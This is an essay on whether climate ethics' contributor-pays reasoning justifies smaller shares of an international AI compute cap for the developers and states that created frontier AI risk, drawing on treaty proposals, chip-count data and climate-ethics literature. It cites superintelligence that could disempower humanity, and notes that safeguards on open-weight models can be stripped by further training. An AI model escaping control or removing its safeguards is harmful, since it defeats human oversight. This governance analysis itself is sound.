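# Contributor-pays reasoning: should those who created frontier AI risk get smaller shares of a compute cap?

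## What a compute cap would divide, and why the causes of the risk might matter

Contributor-pays reasoning holds that people who cause a problem should bear the cost of dealing with it, in proportion to what they contributed. Philosophers have developed the idea most fully in climate ethics, usually under the name "polluter pays", to decide which countries should pay for the effects of greenhouse gases. A similar question could arise if governments limited the world's AI computing power because they feared a catastrophe. Someone would have to decide how to divide what remained, and the companies and countries that built the most powerful systems would be obvious candidates for smaller shares. Nobody appears to have published a full argument for giving them less. Such an argument has to draw on climate ethics and existing proposals for limiting AI, and the reasoning from climate ethics may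 not hold for AI.

### Counting compute

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. During training, a program adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until the model performs well; each later use of the finished model also takes compute. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. They measure a stock of hardware in chips, and since chips differ in speed, they often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so sixteen of them running at that speed would take about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, while 100,000 would take about three hours. Real training runs reach less than half of peak speed, so both times would more than double.

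AI chips are harder to copy and easier to count than ideas or data. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the price of a single chip at tens of thousands of dollars in its *Topic Overview* (2026). Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, needs these chips in bulk. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the leading clusters already held more than 100,000 of them and cost billions of dollars, and facilities of that size are hard to hide. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that only a few companies design AI chips (Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, for example) and only a few factories make them, nearly all within reach of the US or Chinese government.

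So governments could find most of the chips, track where new ones go, and set a limit, but they would have to keep revising it as algorithms improve. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a historical estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a fixed amount of compute could achieve after two years what initially required nine times as much.

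### The danger behind a cap

A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the world's AI compute or on its growth. Governments could want one to save electricity or protect jobs, but the caps that raise the question of blame are meant to prevent a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, describe several possible catastrophes. Malicious users might develop new biological weapons. A state that expected AI to undo its nuclear deterrent might strike first. Governments might use AI for surveillance and propaganda on a scale that entrenches their power. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive all of these. They worry most about superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because nobody knows how to give such a system goals compatible with human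 interests, and it could permanently disempower humanity or kill everyone.

They acknowledge that experts disagree, and report that many put the chance of extinction at around 10%. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform humans. These estimates are judgements that can't be checked against past extinctions. Someone who puts the danger near zero has no reason to want a cap or to argue about its shares. How to divide a cap becomes a question only once governments find the danger serious enough to act on.

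A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, create most of the risk from frontier AI, but everyone is exposed to it. If a cap raises the price of AI services, a hospital in Nairobi will be paying to limit a danger that arose mainly in California and a few Chinese cities. Contributor-pays reasoning is an attempt to turn the complaint that this is unfair into an argument about who should give something up.

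### What different caps leave to divide

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give no country a quota for frontier training, because it bans all training runs above 10^24 FLOP by anyone. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. Developers passed the upper limit some time ago. Scher and colleagues use estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 FLOP for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

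That leaves access to chips. Owners could keep running existing models, but any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. A coalition could grant unequal access to those facilities, and Scher and colleagues suggest offering AI infrastructure for permitted uses to encourage other states to join. Although the ban's terms are the same for all, the leader gives up the most, without anyone having to show that it deserves to. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the ban's downsides.

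Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit the share of its compute that each company uses for capabilities research, the work of making models more powerful, without limiting the company's total. In their illustration, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19% and gives most of the difference to serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year. Applying the same percentage to every company would preserve whatever proportions exist when the rule starts. Under a 15% limit, a company with a million chips could use 150,000 of them for capabilities research, while a rival with 100,000 chips could use only 15,000. A contributor-pays version would set a lower percentage for companies that had done more to create the risk.

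There is much more to divide in Plan A, the policy programme at the centre of *AI 2040*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published this scenario in July 2026, explicitly as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. AI development continues, but superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, when the group would otherwise have had it arrive. Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, writes in *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, move existing chips into licensed data centres that both can inspect, and set a ceiling on how capable AI may become. They raise the ceiling at the same time and rate. Other countries that accept the rules get data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and some of the wealth.

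*ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* summarizes the plan, including its economic side. Under the plan, the world limits how fast new compute and robots come into use, governments auction permits for the scarce capacity, and the proceeds fund a dividend for citizens. An auction divides capacity among firms by their bids, so a firm's past doesn't affect its share unless the government writes it into the rules.

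An equal ceiling on capability does not settle how to divide capacity among countries. Two countries could both run models at the ceiling while one had ten times as many chips to run them on. Alexander illustrates why that would matter with an example in which the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%. If they started level, the American economy would be nine times as large after ten years, and China would have reason to fear it. To address this, the scenario confines AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. It also rebalances things like countries' shares of robots, according to *introduction for and reactions to plan a*, a long commentary on the scenario.

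Plan A's controls apply to AI chips and leave ordinary laptops and phones alone, but that could change. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes two fallbacks in case production of consumer hardware heads towards twice its current level: redesigning the chips so that they are useless for training AI, or introducing cap-and-trade. Under cap-and-trade, which many governments already use for carbon emissions, an authority sets a total and issues permits that holders can buy and sell. Someone must first decide who gets the permits, which has caused much dispute in climate negotiations.

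### What a share would be worth

Demand for AI chips already exceeds supply, as Epoch AI notes. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. New capacity has grown more slowly. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Even if total capacity grew only 2.5-fold a year, a two-year freeze would leave the world with about a sixth of the compute it would otherwise have had. Under a looser cap that let capacity double each year, three quarters of the total would be new after two years. Much of what such a cap divides is therefore compute that nobody owns yet, so a leading developer given a smaller share could keep its existing chips and grow more slowly.

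A share of the cap could become much more valuable. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written for an earlier scenario from the same forecasters, projected that a leading company would use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of superintelligent AIs, each thinking at fifty times human speed. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy where AI can do every essential task. In that model, physical capital such as compute and robots becomes the bottleneck, and its owners' share of all income approaches 100%. The paper includes state-issued permits for compute and robots among proposed policies for spreading the gains. If the model is even roughly right, a country's share of compute would largely determine its share of world income. Both works describe economies that do not exist yet, so it would be unwise to rely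 on their numbers, but they explain why countries might fight over a few percentage points of the cap.

### The question about shares

A share is the part of the capped compute that a state or developer may hold or use. A baseline share is what that party would get if its contribution to the risk were ignored. The question is whether a party should get less than its baseline share because it helped create the risk that the cap is meant to reduce.

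A "yes" can take many forms, and a simple formula helps to show what any of them involves. Write b_i for party i's baseline share, c_i for its portion of the total contribution to the risk, and λ for the weight of contribution, from 0 (none) to 1. Multiply each baseline by 1 − λc_i, then rescale so that the shares add up to the whole cap:

s_i = b_i(1 − λc_i) / Σ_j b_j(1 − λc_j)

Suppose three parties have baselines of 40%, 40% and 20%, and produced 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk (the numbers are invented). With λ at one half, their final shares are about 35%, 42% and 23%. The party that produced 30% of the risk ends up above its baseline because the total is fixed, so whatever one party loses goes to the others, including those that also produced much of the risk. Governments could avoid this by leaving the withheld compute unused, which in this example would shrink the whole cap by 19%.

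Each country's share also depends heavily on the baseline. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so equal shares per person would take away most of its compute even without an adjustment for contribution, whereas a baseline that followed present holdings would protect its position. If someone favours equal shares per person because the leaders in AI brought on the danger, that baseline already accounts for their contribution, and reducing their shares again for the same reason would count it twice.

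Other claims on compute don't depend on who caused the risk. A poor country might ask for more because its clinics need it, and a company might ask for more because it spent billions on data centres. Both are reasons for a larger share, and they belong in the argument over the baseline. The investment claim is awkward because the same data centre may be the best evidence both of the company's investment and of its contribution to the risk. Smaller shares could also be proposed for whoever would use compute most dangerously from now on. That proposal is based on future conduct, so it could apply to a newcomer that did nothing to create the risk.

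### Three principles and a flooded kitchen

Maya, Tom and Priya share a house. Maya does Tom's laundry as a favour and fills the old washing machine so full that a hose bursts and floods the kitchen. Tom still gets his clean shirts. Priya was away all week, and she earns more than the other two together. The repair costs $900.

Under the contributor-pays principle, those who caused a problem should bear the cost of dealing with it in proportion to their contribution, so Maya pays. Under the beneficiary-pays principle, those who gained from the activity that caused the problem should bear the cost in proportion to their gain, so Tom pays. Under the ability-to-pay principle, those with the most means should bear the cost, whoever caused the problem, so Priya gets a bill for $900.

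The three principles will often pick out the same parties, because the leading AI developers did much to create the risk, stand to gain from the technology and are rich. People can therefore easily think they are arguing from contribution when their real reason is wealth. The cases to examine are those where the principles pick out different parties, such as a rich country with no AI industry, or a university group that published an important training method and never earned anything from it.

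The kitchen is an easier case than a compute cap in at least two respects. First, the floor is already wet, whereas a cap that worked would come before the catastrophe, when the leading developers had exposed others to danger but perhaps harmed nobody. Second, Maya owes money, whereas a leading developer would have to give up compute. One can accept that the developer owes something for the risk and still doubt that it should give up compute for it.

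## The contributor-pays argument in climate ethics

Since the early 1990s philosophers have argued over who should pay for cutting greenhouse gases and for coping with the warming that happens anyway. Those who would charge the big emitters usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. An agent (a person, a company or a country) contributed to a problem.
2. Contributing to a problem gives an agent a duty to bear some of the cost of dealing with it.
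3. The more an agent contributed, the more of the cost it has a duty to bear.
4. So agents that contributed more owe more than agents that contributed less.

Whether an agent contributed is largely a factual question, but the claims about duty are moral. The main writers defend these claims on different grounds, and the grounds they choose affect who counts as a contributor and how much each contributor owes.

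### Why contributors should pay

Shue's *Global environment and international inequality* (1999) starts from a rule that parents everywhere teach their children, which is to clean up their own mess. The rule discourages people from making messes that do more harm than good, but Shue thinks its fairness matters at least as much. Someone who keeps the benefit of making a mess and leaves others to deal with it has gained at their expense, presumably without asking them. Shue concludes that they may demand that he carry extra burdens in future, at least large enough to cancel the unfair advantage. Shue applies this to the rich countries, which industrialised by burning fossil fuels while the damage spread over the whole world.

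Shue's account differs slightly from the view that the duty grows with the contribution. Suppose two countries emit the same amount of carbon dioxide, and one builds a modern economy with the energy while the other burns off gas at badly run oil wells. They did the same damage, so they would owe the same if only contribution mattered. But the country with the modern economy gained a much larger advantage, so on Shue's account it would owe more.

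The economist Eric Neumayer, who measures contribution against a fair share, argues in *In defense of historical accountability for greenhouse gas emissions* (2000) that governments should count past emissions when they divide future rights to emit. Part of his reasoning is that warming depends on gases accumulated over a long time, so a single recent year is the wrong thing to measure. He also appeals to the polluter-pays principle and to equality of opportunity. He argues that nobody owns the atmosphere's capacity to absorb gases, so everyone should have an equal chance to use it, whenever and wherever they live.

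Neumayer turns this into a "historical emission debt". For each past year, he takes the part of a country's emissions that is still in the air and subtracts what the country would have been allowed based on its share of world population. If a country had 5% of the world's people and produced 20% of the gas remaining from that year, three quarters of its gas counts as excess. He adds up these yearly differences to get the debt, which he would subtract from the country's future quota. A country that always emitted exactly its per-person share owes nothing, even though it contributed to warming.

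According to figures that Neumayer cites, developed countries had about 21% of the world's people and produced 73.6% of carbon dioxide emissions in 1987, but were responsible for 85.9% of the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1800. Counting past emissions increased their share of responsibility, though it would have been the largest either way.

Singer (2002), in *One World*, relied less on history. He treated the atmosphere as a common resource and proposed equal shares per person as a fair starting point. He estimated that the United States was using five times its share, while China was using about 75% of its share and India about 35%. This comparison used emissions at the time, so the United States would have exceeded its share even if Americans had never burned coal before.

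Singer (2006) discusses past pollution more directly in a later commentary, *Ethics and Climate Change*. He imagines 200 villages around a lake. They all fish in it and put their waste into it, and experts warn that the fish will die unless the total waste falls. The villages must agree on a limit and give each village a quota. One possibility, Singer writes, is that the villages that put in the most waste in the past get the lowest quotas, and perhaps also compensate the others for lost fish. The lake is probably the closest example in this literature to a compute cap, because the villages are dividing a limited permission and not just a bill. Singer does not say whether past pollution should decide the shares. He sees little practical need to choose among these principles, because equal shares per person and larger sacrifices by the better-off would also put most of the burden on developed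 countries.

The political theorist Simon Caney examines the principle more critically in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* (2005). No one can trace a particular flood to a particular power station, so a rule that makes each polluter pay for the specific harm it did would be useless for climate change. Caney therefore applies the principle to polluters as a group. Together they caused the warming, and each should pay in proportion to what it emitted. He notes that the European Union expressly rejected this collective approach in its 2004 directive on environmental liability.

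Caney also asks who the polluters are. Individuals drive cars, companies burn fuel, states permit both, and international bodies such as the World Trade Organization may encourage the growth that drives emissions. Shue and Neumayer write mostly about countries. He replies that they need to show why a country is the right unit to charge, since charging a country also charges residents who emitted very little.

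Caney also objects that the principle is incomplete. To say that someone has polluted too much, we must first say how much they were entitled to pollute. Neumayer proposes equal shares per person, and Shue must assume some entitlement when he calls an advantage "unfair". The principle also gives no guidance on who should step in when polluters refuse to pay. Caney still accepts a limited version, in which those who have exceeded a fair quota since 1990 should compensate others.

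### Dead, ignorant and poor emitters

Caney's limits come from three objections common in the literature. The most obvious is that many emitters are dead. Meyer and Sanklecha's *Climate Justice and Historical Emissions* cites an estimate that industrialised countries produced more than three times as many emissions as developing countries between 1850 and 2002. People who died long ago produced much of that, so charging today's Britons for emissions from Victorian factories seems to make the wrong people pay.

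Shue replies that today's Britons are connected to the Victorians. A child born in Belgium in 1975 could expect far better medical care, food and schooling than a child born in Bangladesh that year, largely because earlier Belgians had industrialised. Neumayer makes the same point about living standards. Caney answers that this abandons the contributor-pays principle, because the Belgian child would owe something for having benefited, even without having polluted.

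He also doubts that the child benefited, because of the philosopher Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. Without industrialisation, people would have met different partners and had children at different times, so the particular people now alive in Belgium would never have existed. We therefore cannot say that they would otherwise have been poorer. Caney admits that Parfit left open whether bringing people into existence can benefit them.

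Another answer to the objection is to charge the country itself. Britain polluted and still exists, so it can pay. Neumayer points out that most young Germans seem to accept that they are accountable as a people for Nazi crimes they did not commit, and that Swiss banks came under strong pressure to pay for wrongs from the same period. Caney thinks charging the country is unfair to citizens who never had a say. He imagines two families, one of which sent a boy to Eton several generations ago while the other sent theirs to an ordinary school. Nobody, he argues, would give the Eton boy's descendant a worse education today to make up for the difference.

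The Eton case is persuasive about families and fairly persuasive about nations, whose citizens mostly did not choose to join. It is less persuasive about companies, which Caney mentions only briefly. A company keeps its debts when its managers leave, and people who buy its shares hoping for profit also accept the risk of old liabilities.

The second objection is that early emitters did not know the effects of their emissions. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius published a warning about carbon dioxide in 1896, but Neumayer accepts that the public and decision-makers became aware of the greenhouse effect only in the mid-1980s. Caney reports that Singer puts the date at 1990. Ignorance does not excuse later emissions, so the dispute is about emissions from before people could reasonably have known.

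Shue thinks emitters who did not know about the harm they were causing are still responsible for it. In his view, it would be wrong to punish the owners of old coal-burning factories, for instance by demanding double or triple damages, but it is fair to hold them responsible for the damage they did. Someone who says "I broke it, but I want you to clean it up" treats the other person as a servant. Neumayer adds that courts often make people pay for damage they caused in ignorance. Caney is not convinced. He asks why it is fair to send people a large bill for what they could not have foreseen if it is unfair to punish them for it. He thinks Shue considers only the people who need protection and forgets those who have to pay for it.

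Suppose the hose that flooded the kitchen had a hidden defect that Maya could not have found. Someone must still pay the $900 bill, and it still seems odd to send it to Priya, who was away all week. Shue is right that Maya has more reason to pay than a bystander does. But many people would now want the housemates to split the bill, and Shue's distinction between punishment and responsibility doesn't explain why Maya should pay all of it.

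Caney also mentions the reply that, even before the evidence was conclusive, emitters may have had enough reason for suspicion that they should have been cautious. On this view, how far back the duty goes depends on how much evidence makes caution obligatory.

Finally, a country may have polluted heavily and still be unable to pay without leaving its people in poverty. Caney thinks such a country should not have to pay. But if it suddenly became rich for reasons unrelated to its pollution, most people would expect it to pay for the damage. He concludes that its contribution matters even while it is poor, and that poverty is a separate reason not to make it pay.

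If all three objections succeed at least in part, a large share of the cost has no payer. The dead cannot pay, the excusably ignorant and the poor perhaps should not, and some of the rest will refuse. Warming continues in the meantime, so many philosophers turned to the beneficiary-pays and ability-to-pay principles. Caney assigns the unpaid part to the most advantaged people, and Caney (2009) again gives polluter pays an important role while arguing that it needs revision. McLaughlin, in a thesis on sharing climate burdens, defends ability to pay in its own right and adds that it can act as a proxy for historical responsibility. The switch changed fairly little about who pays for climate change, because the richest countries were also the largest past emitters. The objections also only reduce what contributors owe, and do not excuse an emitter who knew about the danger and can afford to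 pay.

### Brazil, Rio and The Hague

Diplomats had begun to use similar ideas before most of these papers appeared. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments declared that states have "common but differentiated responsibilities" for the environment because they have contributed differently to its degradation. This means that every state must do something, but some must do more. As Caney points out, the developed countries accepted their responsibility both because of the pressure their societies place on the environment and because of the technology and money they command. The wording therefore suits both people who would charge contributors and people who would charge the rich. The United States formally rejected any reading that implied legal liability.

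Governments used the same phrase in that year's United Nations climate convention. They acknowledged in its preamble, as Neumayer notes, that most past and current emissions had come from developed countries, but they did not say how much more any country should therefore do. *Treaty Norms and Climate Change Mitigation* (2009) argues that any legitimate later treaty must place much heavier burdens on industrialised countries, but people who accept this can still disagree about whether the reason is those countries' past emissions or their wealth.

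Brazil proposed a more exact rule in 1997, during the negotiations that led to the Kyoto Protocol. Governments would set a total emission cut for the industrialised countries and divide it among them according to how much each had contributed to the rise in global temperature. Some of the carbon dioxide from coal that Britain burned in 1900 is still in the air, so Britain would have had to cut more than a country with the same emissions in 1990 but a much shorter industrial history. Brazil also wanted countries that missed their targets to pay into a fund for clean development in poorer countries.

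The negotiators did not adopt the formula. They sent it to a scientific advisory body for study and settled the Kyoto targets by bargaining, although the proposed fund developed into a scheme that gave rich countries credit for financing cleaner projects elsewhere. The likely cost helps explain their reluctance. Neumayer cites a calculation that cutting global emissions by 16.5% by 2020 would cost the developed countries and the former Soviet bloc about $119 billion if emission permits were based on past emissions, and about $914 billion if everyone in the world had an equal share. Also counting their historical emissions against them would have raised the cost further.

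In an advisory opinion on 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' highest court, unanimously affirmed that states have legal obligations on climate change, including a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. The opinion does not bind states but carries considerable authority. According to ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), a summary from a network of environmental lawyers, the court treated common but differentiated responsibilities as a guiding principle for interpreting the law. ASIL, the American Society of International Law, reports that countries in the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, must act with due diligence in line with that principle. The court linked the principle to a fair division of burdens based on past and current emissions and each state's capabilities and circumstances.

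The Court also concluded that people harmed by climate change may be entitled to reparations (Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere 2025, *ICJ*). In the Court's view, the legal wrong is the breach of an obligation, such as a failure to take reasonable care, and not the emission of greenhouse gases as such. A state that emitted a great deal without breaching any obligation would owe no reparations, though Shue would still expect it to carry an extra burden. The Court gave past contributions some weight in deciding how much effort the law demands of each state, but it did not endorse anything like Brazil's formula.

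### The argument restated for AI

Two classic objections to contributor-pays, that many contributors are dead and that some are poor, are much weaker for frontier AI. The field is young, so most of the people who built it are alive and most of their companies still exist. The leading developers are not poor. The objection that contributors acted in ignorance could still matter, depending on what developers could have known at each stage.

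The argument for AI needs to be longer than the climate version, because the cap would come before any catastrophe and the payment would be in compute. It runs as follows:

1. Some developers and states contributed more than others to the risk that led governments to adopt the cap.
2. Contributing to that risk gives an agent a duty to bear some of the cost of reducing it, even if no catastrophe has occurred.
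3. The more an agent contributed, the more of that cost it has a duty to bear.
4. The right way for an agent to meet this duty is to accept a smaller share of the capped compute than it would otherwise get.
5. So, other things being equal, the more an agent contributed to the risk, the further its share should fall relative to its baseline.

The claim that contributions were unequal requires deciding whose contributions to count and how to measure them. Climate negotiators can at least count tonnes of gas, but there is no agreed way to measure contributions to AI risk. Caney's question about whether to count by individual, company or state also arises for AI.

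A duty to pay for risk is harder to defend than a duty to pay for damage. Shue's principle concerns people who have imposed costs on others, and someone who was put at risk but not harmed may have borne no cost. Caney's point about entitlements also applies. If developers are entitled to impose a small amount of risk, as drivers are, perhaps they owe something only for the excess.

Making the duty proportional assumes that one can divide the risk among those who created it. This is roughly true of carbon dioxide, since a country that emits twice as much adds about twice as much warming. It may not be true of a danger that appears only once several companies' discoveries are combined.

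Singer's lake example offers some support for giving contributors smaller shares of compute, because the villages that filled the lake with waste would lose some of their permission to add more. But a developer could instead pay money, for example by funding safety research, and keep its full share of compute.

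## Who contributed to frontier AI risk, and how to measure it

The argument for smaller shares starts from the claim that some developers and states contributed more than others to the risk behind the cap. Almost nobody would deny this when comparing OpenAI with a hospital in Nairobi. Comparing OpenAI with Google DeepMind, or the United States with China, is much harder because the ranking depends on the measure used.

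### Counting compute

Compute is the natural measure to start with, because developers have made their systems more capable largely by using more of it, and because chip purchases and electricity use leave records. One could count all the operations a developer has ever run, or only the capacity it uses now.

This choice noticeably changed Neumayer's climate figures, but it matters less for AI because compute has grown so fast that most of it was used recently. If a developer's compute quadruples every year, the last twelve months account for three quarters of all the compute it has ever used. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's capacity rose from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. If growth was steady within each year, about 80% of OpenAI's compute over those two years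 came in 2025.

A cumulative total therefore gives very little weight to pioneers. In 2020 many researchers concluded from OpenAI's GPT-3 that larger models would keep getting better. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which came out in 2025. Measured by training compute, R1 counts as a far larger contribution, which seems backwards if the question is who set the field's direction.

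For present use, Epoch AI published estimates in September 2026 of the compute that five American developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers:

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
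| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

OpenAI probably ranked first, but its range overlaps so much with Google DeepMind's that the order could easily be reversed. Together the five used about 6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 16 million were operating worldwide, so others used most AI compute, for things like advertising systems and smaller companies' models.

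The method matters if these numbers are to decide how much compute a company loses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that OpenAI disclosed having 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI infers from Nvidia's sales which Nvidia chips OpenAI probably had, and uses this to convert the capacity into a number of chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives a similar figure, 1.64 million. The Anthropic figure is less reliable because it rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. No company would let a rival's guess decide how much compute it had to give up. For Google and Meta, it is hard to separate frontier AI compute from compute used for other systems, such as those that choose advertisements.

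The table also counts all uses of compute equally. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and serving customers, and helping a student with Roman history may not add as much to the danger as training a stronger model does. One alternative is to count only training compute. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the estimated training compute of notable models by country, as of August 2026, and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. But most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, so a total based on finished models leaves out much of the compute used to develop them.

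### China's share by ownership, location and use

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The five largest American owners (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) had over 70%, and Google alone had about a quarter. When a developer rents chips, Epoch AI credits them to the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic own almost nothing by this measure. The Chinese figure likewise leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and it also excludes smuggled chips.

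China's share by location is about twice as large. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records and domestic production data, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. China's share of the number of chips is higher, about 18%, because its chips are weaker on average, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). An older Epoch AI estimate gave China 15% of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025. That estimate used a list of known clusters, so the drop to 10% may be due more to the different method than to any change in China.

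Smuggling accounts for part of the gap between ownership and location. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of all the compute in the country. It made separate estimates from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and evidence of sales inside China, and the two ranges overlap substantially. Adding the median to the chips that Chinese companies bought openly would raise those companies' share from about 5% to about 8%.

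No comparable figure exists for who uses compute. For example, a Chinese developer might rent an American company's chips in a Malaysian data centre. That compute would count as Malaysian by location and American by ownership, but the Chinese developer would decide what to train on it.

That decision is a good reason to measure contribution by use. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The chips stayed in Memphis and kept the same owner, but a different company now chooses what they do. Measuring by location would also give developers a reason to build in whichever country had the most generous share. Use is the best measure in principle, but it is also the one with the worst data for one of the two countries that matter most.

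### Methods, weights and races

Some important contributions took hardly any compute. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. They trained their largest version on eight chips in three and a half days. A measure based on published methods might rank Google first among companies for that paper alone. But the researchers were trying to improve machine translation, and whether Google owes anything for the paper depends partly on what they could have known about the danger.

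Releasing a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, also contributes to risk but isn't counted in compute figures. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model, and can usually remove its safeguards with a little further training. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in 2023 and DeepSeek released those of R1 in 2025, while Anthropic keeps its Claude models' weights secret. Counting these releases would move Meta above Anthropic and make China's contribution look much larger than its 5% or 10% share of compute. Open weights also help independent safety researchers, so this measure needs an estimate of their benefits.

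Ranking developers by who first reached a dangerous capability gives yet another order. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. This measure would count against Anthropic for being first. But the public knows about the possible risk because Anthropic tested its model and published the result, and a developer that never ran such tests would have nothing counted against it. Governments that wanted to use this measure would have to run the tests themselves.

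If contribution is measured by who sped up the AI race, OpenAI is the obvious candidate. Epoch AI credits the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 with starting the AI boom, and Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled the following year. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, held it back for safety research. But Google, Meta and Anthropic all chose to follow OpenAI, so they are responsible for part of the speed-up.

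Governments could combine these measures into a single score, but the weights they chose would determine the result, and each company would lobby for the weights that suited it. A handful of American companies and the leading Chinese developers come near the top on almost every measure, and most of the world's companies and governments come near the bottom on all of them. That is enough to say that contributions were unequal, and perhaps to sort parties into two or three broad bands, but not to assign precise shares of the risk, such as 30% to OpenAI and 25% to Google.

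### Everyone else in the chain

AI developers depend on suppliers, investors and customers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Amazon buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, investors pay for the data centres, and customers pay to use the models. If each party were held responsible for all the compute it helped supply, fund or use, the same chip would be counted several times. So one must either divide the contribution along the chain or assign it all to one stage.

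The developer is the most sensible place to assign responsibility, because it decides what to train, how to test it and when to release it. Chipmakers make less sense, since Nvidia sells the same chips to AI developers and weather services. Parent companies are harder to leave out. Google DeepMind gets all its compute from Google, which could close it at any time, so a smaller share for the laboratory is also a smaller share for Google. But the reduction should reflect the compute the laboratory uses, not everything Google owns, since Google's other chips run services such as YouTube recommendations and cloud computing.

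The case for holding states responsible depends on what they control. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates activities linked to companies headquartered in a country from activities that take place on its territory. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place on Swiss soil. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position through its companies and four through its territory. Neither link by itself shows that the government controls the activity. The United States has both links, and its government also uses export controls to decide which countries may buy the best chips, so it can hardly claim to be uninvolved. A cap that held both the United States and OpenAI responsible for the same training run would need to avoid counting that run twice.

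Climate negotiators have long argued over a similar problem. Official national figures count emissions where they occur, so a Chinese steelworks adds to China's total even if a German carmaker buys all the steel. In *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action* (2019), the political theorist Ross Mittiga defends a version of polluter pays that assigns emissions to the country that consumes the goods. This tends to help countries such as China that produce many goods for richer customers.

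The same accounting would have the opposite effect for AI. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 served roughly one billion users around the world. If four fifths of that use took place outside the United States (an invented figure), about 40% of OpenAI's compute would move to other countries' accounts, including those of countries much poorer than the United States. American negotiators might therefore strongly favor this proposal.

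The comparison between AI users and buyers of carbon-intensive goods isn't very convincing, though. Making a tonne of steel releases carbon dioxide, and nobody would have made the steel without a buyer. A shopkeeper in Lagos who asks a chatbot to write an advertisement, however, is using a model that already exists, and the danger came mainly from developing it. Her subscription helps pay for the next model, so her contribution isn't zero, but she has no say in how dangerous that model will be.

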